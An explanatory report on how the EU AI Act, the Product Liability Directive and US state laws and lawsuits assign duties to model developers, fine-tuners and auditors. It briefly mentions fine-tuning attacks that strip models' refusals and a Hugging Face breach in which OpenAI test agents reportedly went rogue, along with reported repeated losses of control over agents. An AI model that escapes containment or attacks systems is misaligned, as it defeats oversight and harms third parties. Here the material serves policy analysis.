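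A company can become a model's provider without changing the model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market and another firm builds the model into a product it sells there, the Commission considers that firm the provider. The firm would then have to document training it did not do.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act depends on clear boundaries between roles and on risks that stay fairly stable after launch. Both conditions hold less well for agents, which can take long sequences of actions with tools that someone else selected. They also warn that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of responsibility spread across many firms. For example, a developer could describe its model accurately and still know nothing about the database that a hospital later connects to it.

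### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act mentions that someone can fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when this makes the fine-tuner a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indicator of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

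Almost no ordinary fine-tuning comes close. The computing power needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. Fine-tuning the same model leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the comparison depends only on the tokens. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and the clinical-notes company fine-tunes it on 100 million:

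threshold = 15 trillion / 3 = 5 trillion tokens

share of the threshold = 100 million / 5 trillion = 1/50,000

The company could repeat this training every day for more than a century before it reached the threshold.

A fine-tuner that doesn't know how much computing power was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The second figure can be much stricter than the ordinary test. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ordinary threshold would be a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. The fixed threshold is about 63 times lower, but fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens would still use about 1/800 of the fixed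 amount.

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much safety the model loses, as the ten-example attack by Qi and colleagues showed. Even O'Brien and colleagues' much longer attack on their own filtered models used only about 1/600 of the threshold for those models. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of new abilities. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap ways to improve finished models. Most of these raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

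The European Commission (2025) accepts that few modifications cross its threshold today, but defends the threshold because it expects more to do so as fine-tuners use more computing power. It may still change its approach. It also reasons that a modification above the threshold can change a model's systemic risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. This suggests that a developer's own risk assessment should anticipate smaller modifications, including those that weaken refusals.

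Another, practical argument for a high threshold is that lowering it for every fine-tuner would produce a lot of paperwork and relatively little safety testing. A fine-tuner that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document its changes, summarise its new training data and adopt a copyright policy for that data. None of this would show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. The fine-tuner has to evaluate the model and reduce its risks only if the original model had systemic risk.

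The one-third figure is only an indicator of a significant change, so a small training run that deliberately stripped a leading model's safeguards could arguably count as one. The Commission's FAQ describes the figure more like a fixed rule, but the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. It is also unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would favour treating the developer as the modifier.

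### Independent evaluation under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models with systemic risk, but not to use outside evaluators. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, not the products built on them.

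A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the developer can skip outside evaluation if the model has already proved comparably safe, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and could not secure any.

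The second exception matters because there are so few qualified evaluators. If a developer insisted on approving everything an evaluator publishes, and every suitable organisation refused, a regulator would have to decide whether that offer counted as a reasonable effort. Without a firm answer, a developer might benefit from offering unattractive terms.

The Code's terms cover more access than evaluators have usually received. They mention a model's activations, gradients, output probabilities and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to that version matters because filters can hide what a model would attempt, as AISI's test of Astra showed.

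But the access only has to be "adequate" or "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues point out that appropriate access may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't explain what each involves. They match these standards to their own three levels of access, treating black-box access as current best practice and white-box access as the more innovative option. If regulators accepted that reading, a developer could sometimes comply without showing an evaluator any of the model's internals.

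A developer that doesn't follow the Code must meet the Act's requirements in another way. The Commission expects the developer to explain its methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that the developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Following the Code can also reduce a fine.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office had to rely on cooperation during the first year of the model rules. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, who, unlike METR at OpenAI or Anthropic, would not need the developer's invitation. Most breaches by a model provider carry a maximum fine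 of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office soon used the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes two groups. In one, the Office asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks.

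The Commission has not published the names of the companies in the first group, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that the group included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the companies' answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate a model.

The AI Office oversees model providers and the systems they build on their own models, while national authorities oversee most other systems. A national authority could therefore investigate the company's clinical summariser while the AI Office investigates the model inside it. The two would have to share information to find out whether a change to the model had caused the fault in the product.

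The Act also leaves a gap before release. Its duties for model developers depend largely on whether they put a model on the EU market, although they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission counts some internal use as putting a model on the market, but only if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The prototype in the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI never intended to release, may fall outside that definition.

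### Who pays for an injury

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, while the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, determines who compensates an injured person afterwards. The revised directive explicitly includes software and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Under the revised directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

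The maker of a finished product is liable for its defects. The maker of a component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. An AI model inside a clinical summariser can be such a component.

If the summary that described the patient's severe aortic stenosis as moderate led to the wrong treatment, and the mistake came from a defect in the base model, the patient could claim full compensation from either the software company or the model's developer. If the company's prompt caused the mistake, the developer could defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the product's design and not in the model.

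A firm that *substantially modifies* a product outside the original maker's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. The directive has no threshold based on computing power. Where product-safety law doesn't define the term, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A short fine-tuning run that made a model dangerous could meet that test while using a tiny fraction of the Commission's compute threshold. The fine-tuner could still defend itself by proving that the defect was in a part its change didn't affect.

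That defence may be hard to use if nobody can separate the original fault from the new one. The directive reduces this difficulty for the injured person by letting a court order a company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or its effect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is at least likely. So the firms, which know more about the product, bear more of the risk that its workings remain unclear.

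Contracts can't remove an injured person's rights, but they can affect which firm finally pays. Under the directive, a small software supplier and a manufacturer that uses its component can agree in advance that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from the supplier. This would not protect a small manufacturer that builds on a large developer's model, as the clinical-notes company does.

Makers of free and open-source software are exempt from liability for its defects when they supply it outside commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product can still be liable for the model's defects, so it has a strong reason to test the model first.

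Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, mainly for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data. Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the break-in. Claims against a hospital that only used the summariser would usually fall under national rules on medical negligence.

### US cases about developers and deployers

The most important pending case about safety during development is *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. He alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and created a *public nuisance*, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over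 Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He wants the court to order OpenAI to use secure testing environments and monitoring. Such an order would give OpenAI an enforceable duty before it releases a model.

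OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). As of the mid-November reports, no court had ruled on the allegations.

The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated 80 losses of control as one violation each, two defendants would pay at most $400,000 in total. The court might count violations very differently, but orders to change OpenAI's testing and give up profits could matter more to the company than the penalties.

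In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT, accusing the company of marketing the chatbot while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to the chatbot. These cases may clarify what a developer owes the public, but they don't require a court to divide responsibility between two firms, because OpenAI both trained the model and runs ChatGPT.

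*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of how much responsibility a model's supplier has for someone else's chatbot. A mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her son's suicide, and also sued Google over its alleged role in the underlying technology. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed several claims to proceed, including one that treated Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided the question.

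*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 cases about deployers and their suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Buying a tool doesn't automatically free a deployer from liability, and the supplier may also be liable.

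Blycha and colleagues also argue that firms can't easily excuse harm by calling an agent unpredictable. Courts in several countries ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Published incidents make it easier to show that the company could have. The same reasoning could apply to a fine-tuner that never checked its model's refusals, despite years of published research on how training can weaken them.

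### Audits under US law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, report certain serious incidents and disclose the extent to which they used outside assessors. The law doesn't require them to hire any assessors. SB 53 counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning together with that of the original training, but the revenue threshold exempts small fine-tuners from most of its duties.

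The reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as limited to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation and injured nobody, so California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report it, although the state is suing over the incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on large developers, which will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it relies more on publication and reporting than on audits, and neither law gives an outside assessor a right to examine a model's weights or a company's records.

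Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. These go beyond disclosure because an auditor can check whether a company did what it publicly said, though how much an audit reveals will depend on the auditor's access.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, and each organisation would have set its own methods for testing and monitoring. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence would have given developers a reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. An injured person could also have lost compensation because an auditor missed a fault.

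AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by auditors. Its duties would fall on auditors, and it would not itself require any developer to undergo an audit or open its records. The rules could make audits more trustworthy, particularly when the auditor has other business with the company.

No comparable federal audit requirement is in force. Goyal and colleagues note that some bills would create one for leading AI companies, but proposals such as the FRONTIER Act have no legal force unless they are enacted. The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026 provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could break its commitment to audits without breaking the law.

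These measures mostly concern companies that train leading models. None would require the clinical-notes company to retest a model after a small fine-tuning run.

### Whether fine-tuners should have direct duties

Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with the risks that fine-tuners and other modifiers create. Lawmakers could regulate these firms directly, require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, or rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance. They could also combine these options.

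The main argument for putting duties directly on fine-tuners is that a regulator could act against the firm that created the danger. If only the developer has duties, a fine-tuner can remove the safeguards that the law required, and the regulator may have no power over it. A developer could even set up a subsidiary for training that the law forbids the parent company to do. With direct rules, well-meaning fine-tuners would also know what to check.

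Against this, Williams and colleagues stress the number and variety of firms involved. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, and many appeared to be modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could not examine them all. High costs might lead some small firms to ignore the rules or leave the market, and others might lack the access they need to comply.

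Placing duties on developers avoids much of this. A developer could test how its model behaves after likely modifications, leave a safety margin in its assessment, check the identity of customers who want to fine-tune the model, and monitor what they do. Several developers already claim to take some of these steps. But these controls are much less practical for open-weight models, and even an API provider can't predict every modification. Developers might also respond by banning harmless changes or keeping extensive records of their customers' conversations.

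Liability law can reach harms that nobody listed in advance, and it doesn't require thousands of firms to register. But it acts only after an injury, and the injured person may be unable to prove which firm was careless. The EU directive removes part of that burden of proof for defective products, but if a model became more willing to help criminals, the directive would not apply until someone suffered harm and could bring a claim.

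Williams and colleagues recommend that governments first issue guidance for everyone and that lawmakers, whenever they regulate leading models, require developers to consider modifications. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate the firms that modify models. If they do, the rules would apply only to modifications of models that the law already covers. They would cover a firm that had knowingly and significantly weakened a model's safeguards or had other reasons to believe that the risk had become unacceptable. The firm would have to register and show either that the risk had not risen too far or that it had taken effective precautions.

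| Approach | What makes a fine-tuner responsible | A small run that accidentally weakens refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's guidelines | A significant change, indicated by more than a third of the original training compute | Almost certainly not enough |
| The Product Liability Directive | A substantial modification that creates or increases a hazard, followed by damage | Possibly enough, if the change injures someone |
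| The proposal by Williams and colleagues | Knowingly weakening safeguards, or having reason to believe the risk is unacceptable | Enough only if the fine-tuner learns of a serious problem or should have suspected one |

This approach fits the evidence on fine-tuning better than a compute threshold does, because it depends on what happened to the safeguards. But a firm that compares its model's refusals before and after training may discover a problem that brings it within the rules, while a firm that runs no tests can more easily claim it didn't know. A regulator could remove the advantage of not testing by requiring developers to supply their safety tests and fine-tuners to repeat them on any modified version of a covered model.
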